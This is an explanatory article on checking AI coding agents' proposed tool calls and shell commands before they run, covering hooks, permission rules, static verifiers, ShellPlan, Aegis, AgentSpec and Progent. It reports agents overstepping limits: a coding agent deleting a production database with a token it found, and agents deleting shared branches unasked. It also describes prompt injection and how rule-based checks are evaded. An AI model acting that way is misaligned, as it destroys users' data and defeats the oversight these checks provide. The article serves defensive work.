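# Checking AI agents' actions before they run, and handling credentials safely

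## What is a proposed action, and where can a check stand before it runs?

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out what the model writes. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug, and it will read files, edit them and run the tests, with the model choosing each step based on the result of the last. The model produces only text, and a program has to act on that text before anything happens on a computer, so another program can check the text first.

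A *proposed action* is a command, edit or tool call that the model has written but that has not yet run. Programs that inspect proposed actions range from a short script that looks for one dangerous command to a second language model that compares the action with the user's request. They matter most for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a database. They are limited because the text of an action often leaves out the facts that determine whether it is harmless.

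One example will serve throughout. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to clear old test orders out of staging, the rehearsal copy of the shop's systems. The agent proposes:

`delete_orders(environment="staging", older_than_days=90)`

The request to the database will include an access token, a string of characters that proves the sender may use the system. This token also works on production, the database that holds real customers' orders.

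### From the model's text to a running tool

A tool is a function that a developer makes available to the model, and a *tool call* is the model's structured request to run that function with given arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, called the *harness*, receives tool calls and carries them out.

The loop starts when the harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema that describes the inputs the tool accepts. The model replies with one or more tool calls. Each call contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the identifier lets the harness match results to calls. The harness extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model with the rest of the conversation. The model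 then either calls another tool or stops.

Anthropic adds that the model receives only a tool's schema and results, never the code behind it. So the model that wrote "staging" in the example had no more information about what `delete_orders` does with that word than a person reading the call would have.

A developer can place a check wherever the harness holds a call it has not yet run. This excludes some tools. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and one form of code execution on its own servers, and these have usually finished before the developer's application sees the request, so the developer cannot check them first. An exception is when the model requests a server tool and a local tool together, because control then returns to the application before the server tool runs. But Anthropic says the "vast majority" of tool use involves functions that developers write and run themselves.

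### A hook point in a real framework

A hook is code that a user supplies and that the harness calls at a fixed point in the loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a hook point named PreToolUse, which Anthropic places after the model has written the tool's parameters and before Claude Code processes the call. For the running example, supposing that the deletion tool comes from a server named "shop", the hook would receive something like this (with some session details besides):

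```json
{ "tool_name": "mcp__shop__delete_orders",
  "tool_input": { "environment": "staging", "older_than_days": 90 } }
```

The prefix "mcp" stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. A hook that wants a person to look at the call could answer:

```json
{ "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "ask",
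    "permissionDecisionReason": "Deletes rows from a database" } }
```

Anthropic's example is a script that checks shell commands, the typed instructions that a computer's command line accepts. If a proposed command includes the form of the delete command that removes a whole directory without confirmation, the script returns "deny". Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

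If such a hook finds no problem, it returns no decision, which doesn't approve the call but leaves it to the ordinary permission rules. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides every other answer. On most installations, a hook that crashes, times out or has a mistyped path does not stop the call. Anthropic warns that even exit code 1, the usual Unix signal of failure, lets the action go ahead, and that a hook meant to enforce a rule should exit with code 2. Since version 2.1.295, users can turn on a setting that makes a hook's failure block the call.

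Hooks also have gaps in coverage. When a user names a file in a prompt with the @ sign, Claude Code inserts the contents without any tool call, so no PreToolUse hook fires. On a Windows machine without the Bash shell, commands go through a different tool, PowerShell, so a hook that matches only Bash never runs. A hook can also rewrite a call's arguments after another check has reviewed them, so the call that runs differs from the one that was checked. Claude Code's automatic approval mode can refuse a call that a hook has changed since the review.

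Other frameworks let a check run at much the same point. In Strands Agents, an open toolkit for building agents, an event fires "after tool lookup but before execution begins" (*BeforeToolCallEvent*). Code attached to the event can cancel the call, rewrite it or substitute another tool. A companion event lets users cancel all the calls in a batch at once.

### Verdicts, and the meaning of "static" and "offline"

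The result of a check is its *verdict*: allow, ask or deny. "Ask" means that someone else, normally the user, decides. Claude Code has a fourth verdict, "defer", which pauses an unattended run so that the program that started it can collect an answer and resume the run later. For most purposes, "defer" is the same as "ask" with a longer wait. The written rules used to reach a verdict are the *policy*, and a *false positive* is an acceptable action that the check flags or blocks.

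Who approves an agent's actions has been changing. Claude Code used to prompt the user for approval before running most commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. In this mode, a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether an action is acceptable, reviews any action that simpler rules have not already allowed.

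A *static check* inspects the text or structure of an action without executing it. An *offline check* is a static check that also contacts no outside service and uses no live credential. Some static checks are not offline. For example, *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a sample from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, attaches a check to the Strands event just described. The check is static because it executes nothing, but it is not offline because it sends the arguments to Amazon's content-filtering service, which requires a network connection and an AWS login. AWS also names local alternatives for the same spot, such as matching text patterns or comparing the arguments with the schema, which would be offline checks.

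The sample also submits each text argument separately and skips arguments that are not text. For the `delete_orders` call, it would send only the word "staging" for review, leaving out the 90 and the fact that the tool deletes things. That may be reasonable for a filter meant to catch personal data or forbidden content, but it would be close to useless for checking whether a deletion is safe. A developer who copied the code might not notice the difference.

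A *credential* is a secret that proves identity to a system: a password, an API key (a password for programs) or an access token like the one in the example. A *live credential* is one that a real system would accept now, not a fake or revoked one. Its *scope* is the set of operations and resources it permits. The shop's token has a wider scope than the task needs, because the task concerns staging and the token also gives access to production. One remedy is to withhold the secret from the agent and have a separate component, a credential broker, add it to outgoing requests.

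A check that doesn't use a credential may still have access to one. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code hook inherits nearly all the environment variables of the program that starts it. Developers often keep keys in such variables, so even a script that only compares strings may be able to read a live production token.

Dry runs and sandboxes go beyond static checking because both involve running a tool or action. A *dry run* starts a tool in a mode that reports what it would change without making the change. The tool often has to log in to produce this report. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a running action can reach.

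### Three moments of checking

A check can examine the whole plan before the first step, each action just before it runs, or the record after the run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 studies by when the check happens: 15 check before execution begins, 8 check action by action, 6 check afterwards, and 9 have no defined time. These proportions are rough, because when the team repeated its search in September 2026, it found eleven more studies that all three reviewers accepted, ten of which had been available at the time of the first search.

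A reviewer who reads the whole plan can reject it before anything has happened, but this requires a whole plan to exist. In the loop described above, the model often settles its next step only after seeing the last result, and Dantas and colleagues note that most of the 15 studies assume a finite workflow that someone has laid out in advance. Checking each action as it comes does not require a full plan, but it cannot account for actions the model has yet to write, so a harmful sequence can get through if each step is acceptable alone.

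The survey's terms are easy to misread. It calls checking each action just before it runs "runtime verification", although the action has not started. It calls checking the whole plan "pre-execution" and includes static analysis in that category. Under this scheme, the script that looks for a dangerous delete command does runtime verification, even though it only reads a line of text. Below, a check that executes nothing counts as static, whether it reads a whole plan or a single action just before it runs. *Runtime monitor* refers only to software that observes an action while it executes and may stop it.

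A record of what an agent did serves a different purpose from a check before it acts. Claude Code and Strands offer hooks that run after a tool finishes and receive its output. These hooks can withhold the result from the model, but they cannot undo what the tool did. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *agent trace* for the artifacts of a run, including the instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and final response. They argue that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls were justified. For example, an agent could truthfully report that the old test orders are gone when it also deleted records that nobody asked it to touch. The trace might show the extra deletions, but a check before the call runs cannot use that call's output.

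### Where bad actions come from

A bad action can come from an agent that is mistaken, an agent that someone else has redirected, or a malicious add-on.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes "overeager" behaviour, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, from misjudging what an action will affect, such as by treating a shared resource as a test one. The company's internal incident log includes both. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a codebase), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Neither action looks hostile, and each would have been correct under some reading of the request.

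Attackers redirect an agent through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. The resulting tool call may look just like one the user wanted. The only sign of the injection, if there is one, is that the call doesn't match the user's request. This is one reason Anthropic shows its model judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the material the agent has read.

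Add-ons get less attention. gu-log's *How Anthropic Contains Claude* (2026), a third-party summary of an Anthropic post, lists third-party plugins and MCP tool results among the routes for prompt injection, where hostile instructions reach the agent. An add-on can also do harm more directly, because its author writes the code behind its tools. A tool named `delete_orders` could copy the orders elsewhere before deleting them, and the call would look the same. A check that sees only the call can at most look at where the tool came from. Anthropic tells hook authors to base trust on the recorded source of a server's definition, not on its name. Plugins can also install their own hooks, so a malicious plugin could run its code at the checkpoint itself.

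Anthropic also lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause of a dangerous call, but says it does not currently see this in practice. A check on actions does not need to identify the cause, because it blocks the call in the same way regardless.

### What the line shows

With the definitions in place, here is what someone reading the `delete_orders` call can learn from it.

| Question | Answer available from the call |
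|---|---|
| Which tool will run? | Yes, by name. What the code behind the name does is another matter. |
| With which arguments? | Yes, exactly. |
| Do they match the request? | In part, if the reader also has the user's message. |
| Which database does "staging" point to today? | No. A setting somewhere else determines it. |
| How many rows will go? | No. That depends on the contents of the database when the call runs. |
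| Could the token reach production? | No. The system that issued the token holds that information. |

The developer asked for old *test* orders, but no argument restricts the deletion to test orders. The developer also never said what "old" meant, so the agent chose 90 days. Neither point matters much if staging holds only test data, but a static check could flag both from the text alone.

The unanswerable questions are the dangerous ones, as the software company PocketOS found in April 2026. According to an account collected by the AI Incident Database, its coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task in staging and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records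 a 30-hour outage. The company's founder explained in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same volume and that the token's broad permissions applied across environments. The hosting provider, Railway, ran such deletions immediately and with no way to undo them, though it later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

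Railway published the request, which Abdelwahab reproduces in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The command names an operation, `volumeDelete`, and identifies its target by a string of letters and digits. A reader can see that it would delete a volume, but the command doesn't contain "production" or any other word for the environment, and it doesn't show that the backups would be deleted too.

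## How does a static check read a shell command or a file edit?

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands and file edits. The shell is the program that reads a typed command and starts the programs named in it. Commands and edits are both text, which a static check can compare with the shell's grammar, the programs installed on the machine, the current contents of a file, or rules written in advance.

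Suppose the online shop also has a command-line program named `shopctl`, and the agent proposes its deletion in this form:

`shopctl delete-orders --env staging --older-than 90`

The first word of a shell command names the program, and the second is a subcommand, which selects one of the program's jobs. Words that start with dashes are options, which change how the job runs.

### Can the command run as written?

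Models sometimes misspell a program's name or invent an option. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier that catches such mistakes with three tests. The syntax test uses Bash, a common Linux shell, to parse the command without running it, which would catch an unclosed quotation mark. The program test checks whether the named program is on the machine, which would catch a misspelled name such as `shopclt`. The option test compares each option with a list of those the program accepts, which would catch a misspelled option such as `--enviroment`.

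The verifier builds its list of a program's options from the program's help text and manual page, and treats the options of `git commit` separately from those of `git`. Building the list can take a few seconds but only happens once per program, and a typical check afterwards takes 2.55 milliseconds. The verifier found no options in the help text of about 9% of tools, so it lets every option pass for those tools. To get the help text, it has to run the program with an option such as `--help`. This doesn't execute the proposed action, but it would be unwise if an attacker might have installed the program.

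Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 are valid commands from tldr, a public collection of example commands. Althoubi made the rest by adding four kinds of error to commands, 1,986 of each: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, a false long option (two dashes and a word) and a false short option (one dash and a letter).

| Tests in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
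|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |

The syntax and program tests produced no false positives because each directly checks something a command needs in order to run. Bash can't run a line it can't parse, for example. The option test relies on a list extracted from help text, which is often incomplete or oddly laid out, and it can't distinguish a real option missing from that list from an invented one. The search program `grep`, for instance, accepts both `--color` and `--colour`, so a verifier that had collected only `--color` would flag a valid command that used `--colour`. All 198 false positives were real options that the verifier had failed to extract. They came from 95 tools, with no more than eight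 from any one, so fixing a few help pages would not remove many of them.

A verifier can also abstain on ambiguous options. The most ambiguous have one dash followed by several letters, which may be one option or several short ones run together. When the verifier abstained on these, false positives fell from 10.0% to 7.0%, and it caught as many invalid commands as before. But none of the invalid commands in the benchmark contained a false option of this form, so abstaining could not have made the verifier miss any. The file-search program `find` writes its options this way (`-name`, `-type`), and the abstaining verifier would miss a misspelled one.

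Althoubi's method for labelling commands as valid or invalid has a similar problem. The paper describes the tests that confirmed each command as invalid as independent of the verifier, but the tests it names and the verifier both use Bash's parser, a lookup of the program, and a list of options taken from help text and manuals. The verifier's perfect detection of missing programs and broken syntax is therefore almost automatic. The false-positive rate is better evidence, because people wrote the valid commands with no verifier in mind. But Althoubi kept only commands whose programs were installed, so the program lookup could not produce false positives.

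The benchmark also contains four invalid commands for every valid one, and real agents presumably do much better than that. Althoubi tried 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid. Suppose 50 commands in 1,000 are invalid. At the detection and false-alarm rates measured on the benchmark, the full verifier would catch 48 of them but also flag 95 valid commands, so about two flags in three would be wrong. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program test, and treating a suspicious option as a warning. That seems right, though even the reliable tests have exceptions. Bash's parser rejects fragments of unfinished commands, and the program lookup misses shortcuts that a user has defined within the shell. Althoubi recommends abstaining in those cases too.

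### Edits that land in the wrong place

An invented option usually produces an error message, which the agent can read before trying again. An edit can go wrong without any message. Suppose the shop keeps its clean-up settings in a file:

```
environment = "staging"
older_than_days = 90
```

The agent reads the file and proposes to replace line 2 with `older_than_days = 180`. Before the edit runs, a colleague adds a comment at the top, which moves everything else down one line. Line 2 now holds the environment setting, and the edit overwrites it. The file ends up with two age settings and no environment setting, and the harness reports success. Althoubi calls this a *silent failure*. In a *clean failure*, the edit does not apply and the agent learns that it failed.

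If the agent had instead quoted the text to replace, `older_than_days = 90`, the harness would have found it on line 3 and changed the right line. If the colleague had changed the 90 to 60, the harness would have found no match and returned an error.

To measure how often each kind of failure occurs, Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and wrote the correct final version of every file before applying any edits. Any other result counted as a failure. Althoubi expressed each edit in several formats and altered the files in ways that could plausibly happen after an agent reads a file but before it makes the edit, such as changing the indentation or adding and removing lines above the target.

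| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Wrong with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, closest match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

A unified diff is a standard format for recording changes, with line numbers and some of the unchanged lines around each change. GNU patch, which applies the diff, checks those unchanged lines against the file before making each change.

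Edits by line number all succeeded when the file had not changed. The 99.1% figure measures the damage after a shift of one line, so it isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use. But an agent can easily cause this damage by adding a line near the top of a file and then making a second edit with the old line numbers. Replacing a function by name is risky even in an unchanged file. 12.7% of such edits replaced the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

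An edit that quotes the text it replaces is safe only if the harness refuses it when that text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the harness take the first match instead, silent failures rose from zero to about 2%. Accepting the closest match is even riskier for edits that change several places at once, because each place has less quoted text to identify it, and 39% of those edits went wrong silently.

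These refusals happen in practice. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) compared edit formats on 97 edits. Quoted-text replacement failed on 11 of them, each time because the quoted text occurred in more than one place. Unified diffs did not fail on any of the edits, but they used about 42% more tokens (the units of text that a model writes) than the paper's own format.

Althoubi's remedy, an applier called Robust-Apply, requires a minimum amount of quoted text and applies the edit if that text matches exactly one place. Otherwise, it accepts the closest match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the second-closest match by at least 0.20. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the applier that always takes the closest match. An agent can recover from a refusal by reading the file again,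 so this is often a good trade-off, although someone with thorough tests might prefer the more permissive applier.

Models also seem to be worse at writing edits that rely on line numbers. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write edits in different formats. It solved 14–38% of tasks with formats that rely on line numbers, 46–54% with formats that quote the surrounding text, and 57% when it rewrote the whole file. Adding line numbers to the source code helped, but the line-number formats still did worse. Larger models may well do better. The paper counts the unified diff as a line-number format because the tool used to apply the edits ignored the surrounding lines. The same diff can therefore be safe with a tool that checks those lines and unsafe with one that doesn't.

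Althoubi assumes a buggy or confused agent, not a malicious one, and leaves hostile behaviour to a sandbox. The verifier checks only whether an action can be carried out as written, not whether it is a good idea. If `shopctl` accepts `--env production`, a command to delete production orders passes all three tests. Harmful commands from an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection can pass too, because they can be just as valid. The errors in the benchmarks are artificial, and the results come from a single Linux machine, so the exact rates may not carry over.

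### Allow and deny rules

To stop valid commands that nobody wants, developers write rules. In Claude Code, a developer at the shop could write these:

```json
{ "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(shopctl list-orders *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(shopctl delete-orders *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(shopctl drop-database *)"] } }
```

An asterisk in a rule stands for any text. A developer could use an allow rule to let the agent list orders freely, an ask rule to require approval for deleting them, and a deny rule to stop it from ever dropping the database. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority, so a developer who denies every `shopctl` command can't make an exception for listing orders.

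One shell line can contain several commands, so Claude Code splits it before matching the parts against its rules. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is acceptable, and a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it. Claude Code also asks the user about any command that it can't parse completely or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

Users also add rules, often without realizing it. When someone approves a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file, and a credential in the command can end up in that file too.

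Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. Its rules match the opening words of a command, and if several match, the strictest applies. A command permitted by an allow rule runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own use of these rules: engineers' common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run without approval, while specific dangerous ones need approval or are blocked. This saves a lot of interruptions, but a badly chosen allow rule removes both the prompt and the sandbox.

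Pattern-based rules match the way a command is written, and the same command can usually be written in other ways. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile" and warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule covers the form the model usually produces, which may be enough for an agent that is merely careless.

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested plain patterns on 549 commands, including 220 dangerous ones taken mostly from public collections of attacks. A set of 22 patterns caught 17.3% of the dangerous commands and flagged none of the safe ones. Their own checker, also called CARE, parses each command into a tree and combines scores for how risky the program usually is, whether the command reads or writes a sensitive location, whether it matches any of 139 known patterns, and whether its structure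 is suspicious. Without calling a model, it caught 75.9% of the dangerous commands, flagged 1.8% of the safe ones and took about a third of a millisecond per command.

When Liu and colleagues removed CARE's knowledge of locations, detection fell to 52.7%. On a collection of published exploit code, however, plain patterns did better than CARE on a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, because that code tends to use the same few destructive phrases. When a model generated 600 attack commands for a test in an isolated container, 37% got past the static version of CARE and ran successfully.

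### Two interpretations of one command

Better patterns don't fix the structural problem that a rule-based checker and the shell parse the command separately. If the checker allows the command, the harness passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again from the beginning and may interpret it differently than the checker did.

A static check has trouble reading a shell command the way the shell will, because the command is a small program. The shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of whatever files exist at that moment. It also applies rules about quotation marks and special characters that have accumulated over decades. Each program the shell starts then interprets its own arguments. For example, `find` normally lists files, but with certain options it deletes them. Anthropic handles this case with an exception that stops a general allow rule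 from approving `find` commands that delete, but somebody had to know about the problem to write that exception.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) ran commands in an isolated container and compared their effects with the verdicts of eight production coding agents' checkers. It found that every checker allowed some commands whose effects violated the policy.

A static check doesn't have to parse shell syntax if the agent sends a structured description of its action. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that checks such a description, which gives the operation, the objects it affects and where those objects really are on the disk. If the agent sends a shell command instead, a separate component first translates it into this form and marks anything it can't work out as undecidable. The gate doesn't allow a command if any part of it is undecidable.

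Jing tried the gate on 65 test scripts. Without it, 25 scripts had effects that the policy prohibited, and with it none did. All eight harmless scripts still ran, but that is a small sample, and the result depended on blocking only "deny" verdicts. When Jing also blocked "ask" verdicts, none of the harmless scripts ran, because the gate had returned "ask" for comments and other scaffolding in the files. Jing also found that when translation failed in an earlier version, the gate received an empty list of targets and so allowed the command. Jing changed it to refuse instead. As with the other systems here, only the gate's builder has evaluated it so far.

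### ShellPlan: interpret once, then run that interpretation

Most coding agents already write shell commands. Li's remedy, ShellPlan, lets them keep doing so and ensures that what is checked is also what runs.

ShellPlan begins by compiling the command into a typed plan, a data structure in which every piece has a definite role. For the command `shopctl list-orders --env staging | head -n 20`, which lists orders and keeps the first twenty lines, a simplified plan would look like this:

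```
pipeline
  program: shopctl   arguments: ["list-orders", "--env", "staging"]
  program: head      arguments: ["-n", "20"]
```

ShellPlan can compile only part of the Bash language. When a command uses a feature outside that part, ShellPlan refers the command to a person instead of guessing its meaning.

ShellPlan then checks the plan. The policy must permit each program, and for 20 common utilities a specification also defines the permitted options and number of arguments. ShellPlan refuses unlisted options by default, including ones nobody thought about. These specifications turned out to matter as much as the parsing. An earlier prototype without them still allowed 32 of 55 test cases in which a permitted program caused a prohibited effect through its own arguments. Variables and wildcards get their values only when the plan runs, so ShellPlan checks the arguments again then.

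If the plan passes, ShellPlan executes that same plan. It starts each program directly through the operating system and passes the arguments as separate items. No shell interprets the original text, so there is no second interpretation that could differ from the first.

Approval doesn't change any sandbox the user has set up, so the sandbox may still contain the damage if ShellPlan approves something it shouldn't have.

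### How well it worked

Li compared ShellPlan with a rule-based gate from an existing coding agent, a model judge reached over a network, and no check at all. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones under all four conditions, for 760 runs in total. All three checks received the same list of permitted and forbidden commands. An attack hit means the attack had its intended effect.

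| Check | Attack hits (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Rule-based gate | 56 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6.1 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

The rule-based gate prevented only six of the 62 hits and reduced the number of harmless tasks completed by nine. Li chose stealthy attacks, so the gate might do better against cruder ones. The model judge stopped most attacks and allowed more useful work than ShellPlan, but it took seconds, while the others took milliseconds. The judge allowed six hits and ShellPlan none, but this difference is uncertain because, with 90 runs, ShellPlan's true hit rate could plausibly be as high as 4% and the judge's as low as 3%.

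The models completed 19 fewer harmless tasks under ShellPlan than with no check. Four of the ten harmless tasks accounted for 15 of those losses. These four deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to test whether the models could find another way. The six most capable models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks under ShellPlan and 56 of 60 harmless tasks overall. The four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 harmless tasks with no check to 18 under ShellPlan, because they were much worse at rewriting a command after a refusal. No person was available to approve commands, so every command that ShellPlan would normally have referred to a user failed.

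The paper is a preprint by a single author, Li, who designed ShellPlan, built the attacks and ran the evaluation. As a precaution, Li wrote down predictions before a further test on recorded runs of coding agents and a collection of shell commands, and reported that one prediction failed because ShellPlan's output differed from Bash's on one command. But no independent team has yet repeated the results or tried to break the system.

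In the recorded runs, ShellPlan's approval rate also depended heavily on how the agent wrote its commands. In 48 runs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, ShellPlan approved 75% of the steps that only read data. In 12 runs by another agent, OpenHands, it approved none of the 108 such steps, because OpenHands began every command by changing to the project's directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li proposes adding support for this. Until then, a user of such an agent would be prompted at every step, including the harmless ones.

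Li also proves a limit on which files and programs an approved plan can touch, but the proof covers only the utilities with specifications and assumes that they behave as specified. It does not cover other programs that a developer can permit, including ones that run the project's own code. In the shop, `shopctl` would be one of these. ShellPlan would ensure that the program received exactly the words `--env staging`, but, as with the `delete_orders` call, it could not determine which database those words referred to.

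## How are written rules turned into checks on tool calls?

A tool call is easier to parse than a shell command because the model writes each argument separately and labels it. In `delete_orders(environment="staging", older_than_days=90)`, a check can find the environment without working out where the shell would split the line. This makes it practical to write rules such as "only delete orders from staging". It is harder to turn a company's policy, usually a page or more of ordinary English, into rules that do what the company intended.

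### Does the call fit the tool?

The simplest check compares a call with the tool's schema. The shop could write this schema for `delete_orders` in JSON Schema, a common format:

```json
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "environment": { "enum": ["staging", "production"] },
    "older_than_days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 } },
  "required": ["environment", "older_than_days"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
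```

The word `enum` introduces a list of permitted values. A validator would reject a call that misspelled "staging", gave the age as "ninety" or left out the environment. The last line makes the validator reject any argument that the schema doesn't list. Without that check, if a model invented an argument such as `dry_run=true`, a tool that ignored it would actually delete the orders. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created, uses the same setting in an example of a tool that takes no arguments.

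The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires servers to validate all tool inputs. It also recommends that the harness pass validation errors back to the model, which can often correct a mistake, such as a date in the wrong format, and try again.

A call to delete production orders passes this validation because the tool works on production. The shop could remove "production" from the list, but then nobody could use the tool there. Keeping the rules separate from the schema lets the shop set different limits for different agents.

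### One rule, two calls

Here is a rule the shop might want, in plain pseudocode:

```
rule for delete_orders:
    allow if  environment is "staging"
         and  older_than_days is at least 30
         and  an earlier list_orders call in this run succeeded
              with the same environment and older_than_days
    otherwise deny
```

Suppose the agent has already called `list_orders(environment="staging", older_than_days=90)` and received a list. It then proposes `delete_orders(environment="staging", older_than_days=90)`. All three conditions hold, so the verdict is allow. If it proposes `delete_orders(environment="production", older_than_days=90)` instead, the first condition fails and the verdict is deny.

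The third condition depends on earlier calls in the run, so the checker has to keep a record of them. The condition would stop an agent that listed orders older than 90 days and then tried to delete all orders older than 30 days, but meeting it doesn't show that anyone looked at the list.

### Aegis: a checkpoint between the model and its tools

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source layer between the model's reply and the code that runs the tools. A developer adds two lines to an agent's program to modify the libraries it uses to call the model. When a reply contains a tool call, Aegis sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate checking service and pauses the agent until the service returns a verdict. Calls that don't go through those libraries aren't checked.

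The service works in three stages:

1. It extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep in lists and other structures. If it has to stop early, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, sensitive files and personal data.
3. It validates the arguments against the operator's policies, which are themselves written in JSON Schema.

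A call that violates a policy gets the verdict "block". A call that violates no policy but looks high-risk gets "pending", Aegis's version of "ask", and the agent waits up to five minutes for a person to decide. All other calls run.

For the production deletion, the only text that Aegis would extract is the word "production", which none of its patterns seems to cover. The shop would need a policy. Yuan and colleagues give an example of one, meant to keep database queries read-only:

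```json
{ "not": { "properties": { "query": {
    "pattern": "INSERT|UPDATE|DELETE|DROP|ALTER|CREATE|TRUNCATE" } } } }
```

This rejects any query that contains one of the listed words. Like the earlier shell patterns, it matches text rather than meaning, so it would also block a harmless query that reads a column named `LAST_UPDATED`.

Aegis records each call with its full arguments (which may include secrets), the risks it found and the verdict. It signs each record with a key specific to the agent and includes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the previous record, so altering an old record would break the chain. However, the hash function printed in the paper covers the call, the agent and the time but not the verdict, so it seems someone could change a recorded "block" to "allow" without breaking the chain.

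Yuan and colleagues assembled 48 attacks from published techniques, and Aegis stopped all of them. It flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing an ordinary OR, which resembles a common form of attack. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model often takes to reply.

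The 48 attacks mostly belong to the categories that the patterns target, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the patterns work as designed. It doesn't show how many new attacks Aegis would stop, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues' plain patterns missed most of the dangerous shell commands in their test.

### AgentSpec and Progent: opposite defaults

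Aegis checks its policies against the arguments of one call, so they can't express the shop's condition about an earlier `list_orders` call. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a rule language that can. A rule for the shop might look like this:

```
rule @check_deletion
trigger delete_orders
check   !is_staging
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the check lists the conditions (the exclamation mark means "not"), and the last part sets the response. AgentSpec can respond by asking the user, stopping the agent, having the model reconsider, or running a substitute action. The developer writes `is_staging` as a small Python function, which receives the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. A similar function could look for the earlier `list_orders` call.

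Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions:

```
allow delete_orders
    when environment = "staging" and older_than_days >= 30
    fallback: return "Only staging orders at least 30 days old"
```

The fallback determines what happens if Progent blocks the call. Here, it returns a message that lets the agent try something else.

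The two languages, AgentSpec and Progent, differ most in how they treat a call that no rule covers. AgentSpec allows it, because it intervenes only when all of a rule's conditions hold. Progent checks the call against its forbid rules, then its allow rules, and blocks it if it matches none of them.

Blocking by default requires somebody to list everything a task needs. In Progent, a language model does this by writing a new policy for each request before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy with the new one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while changes that add any require approval.

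Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks like banking and email, with prompt injections planted in the material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. For this test, they automatically approved every added permission to simulate a careless user. The result therefore mostly reflects how well the model wrote narrow policies, rather than the protection from the approval step. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so a real user might have time to read them.

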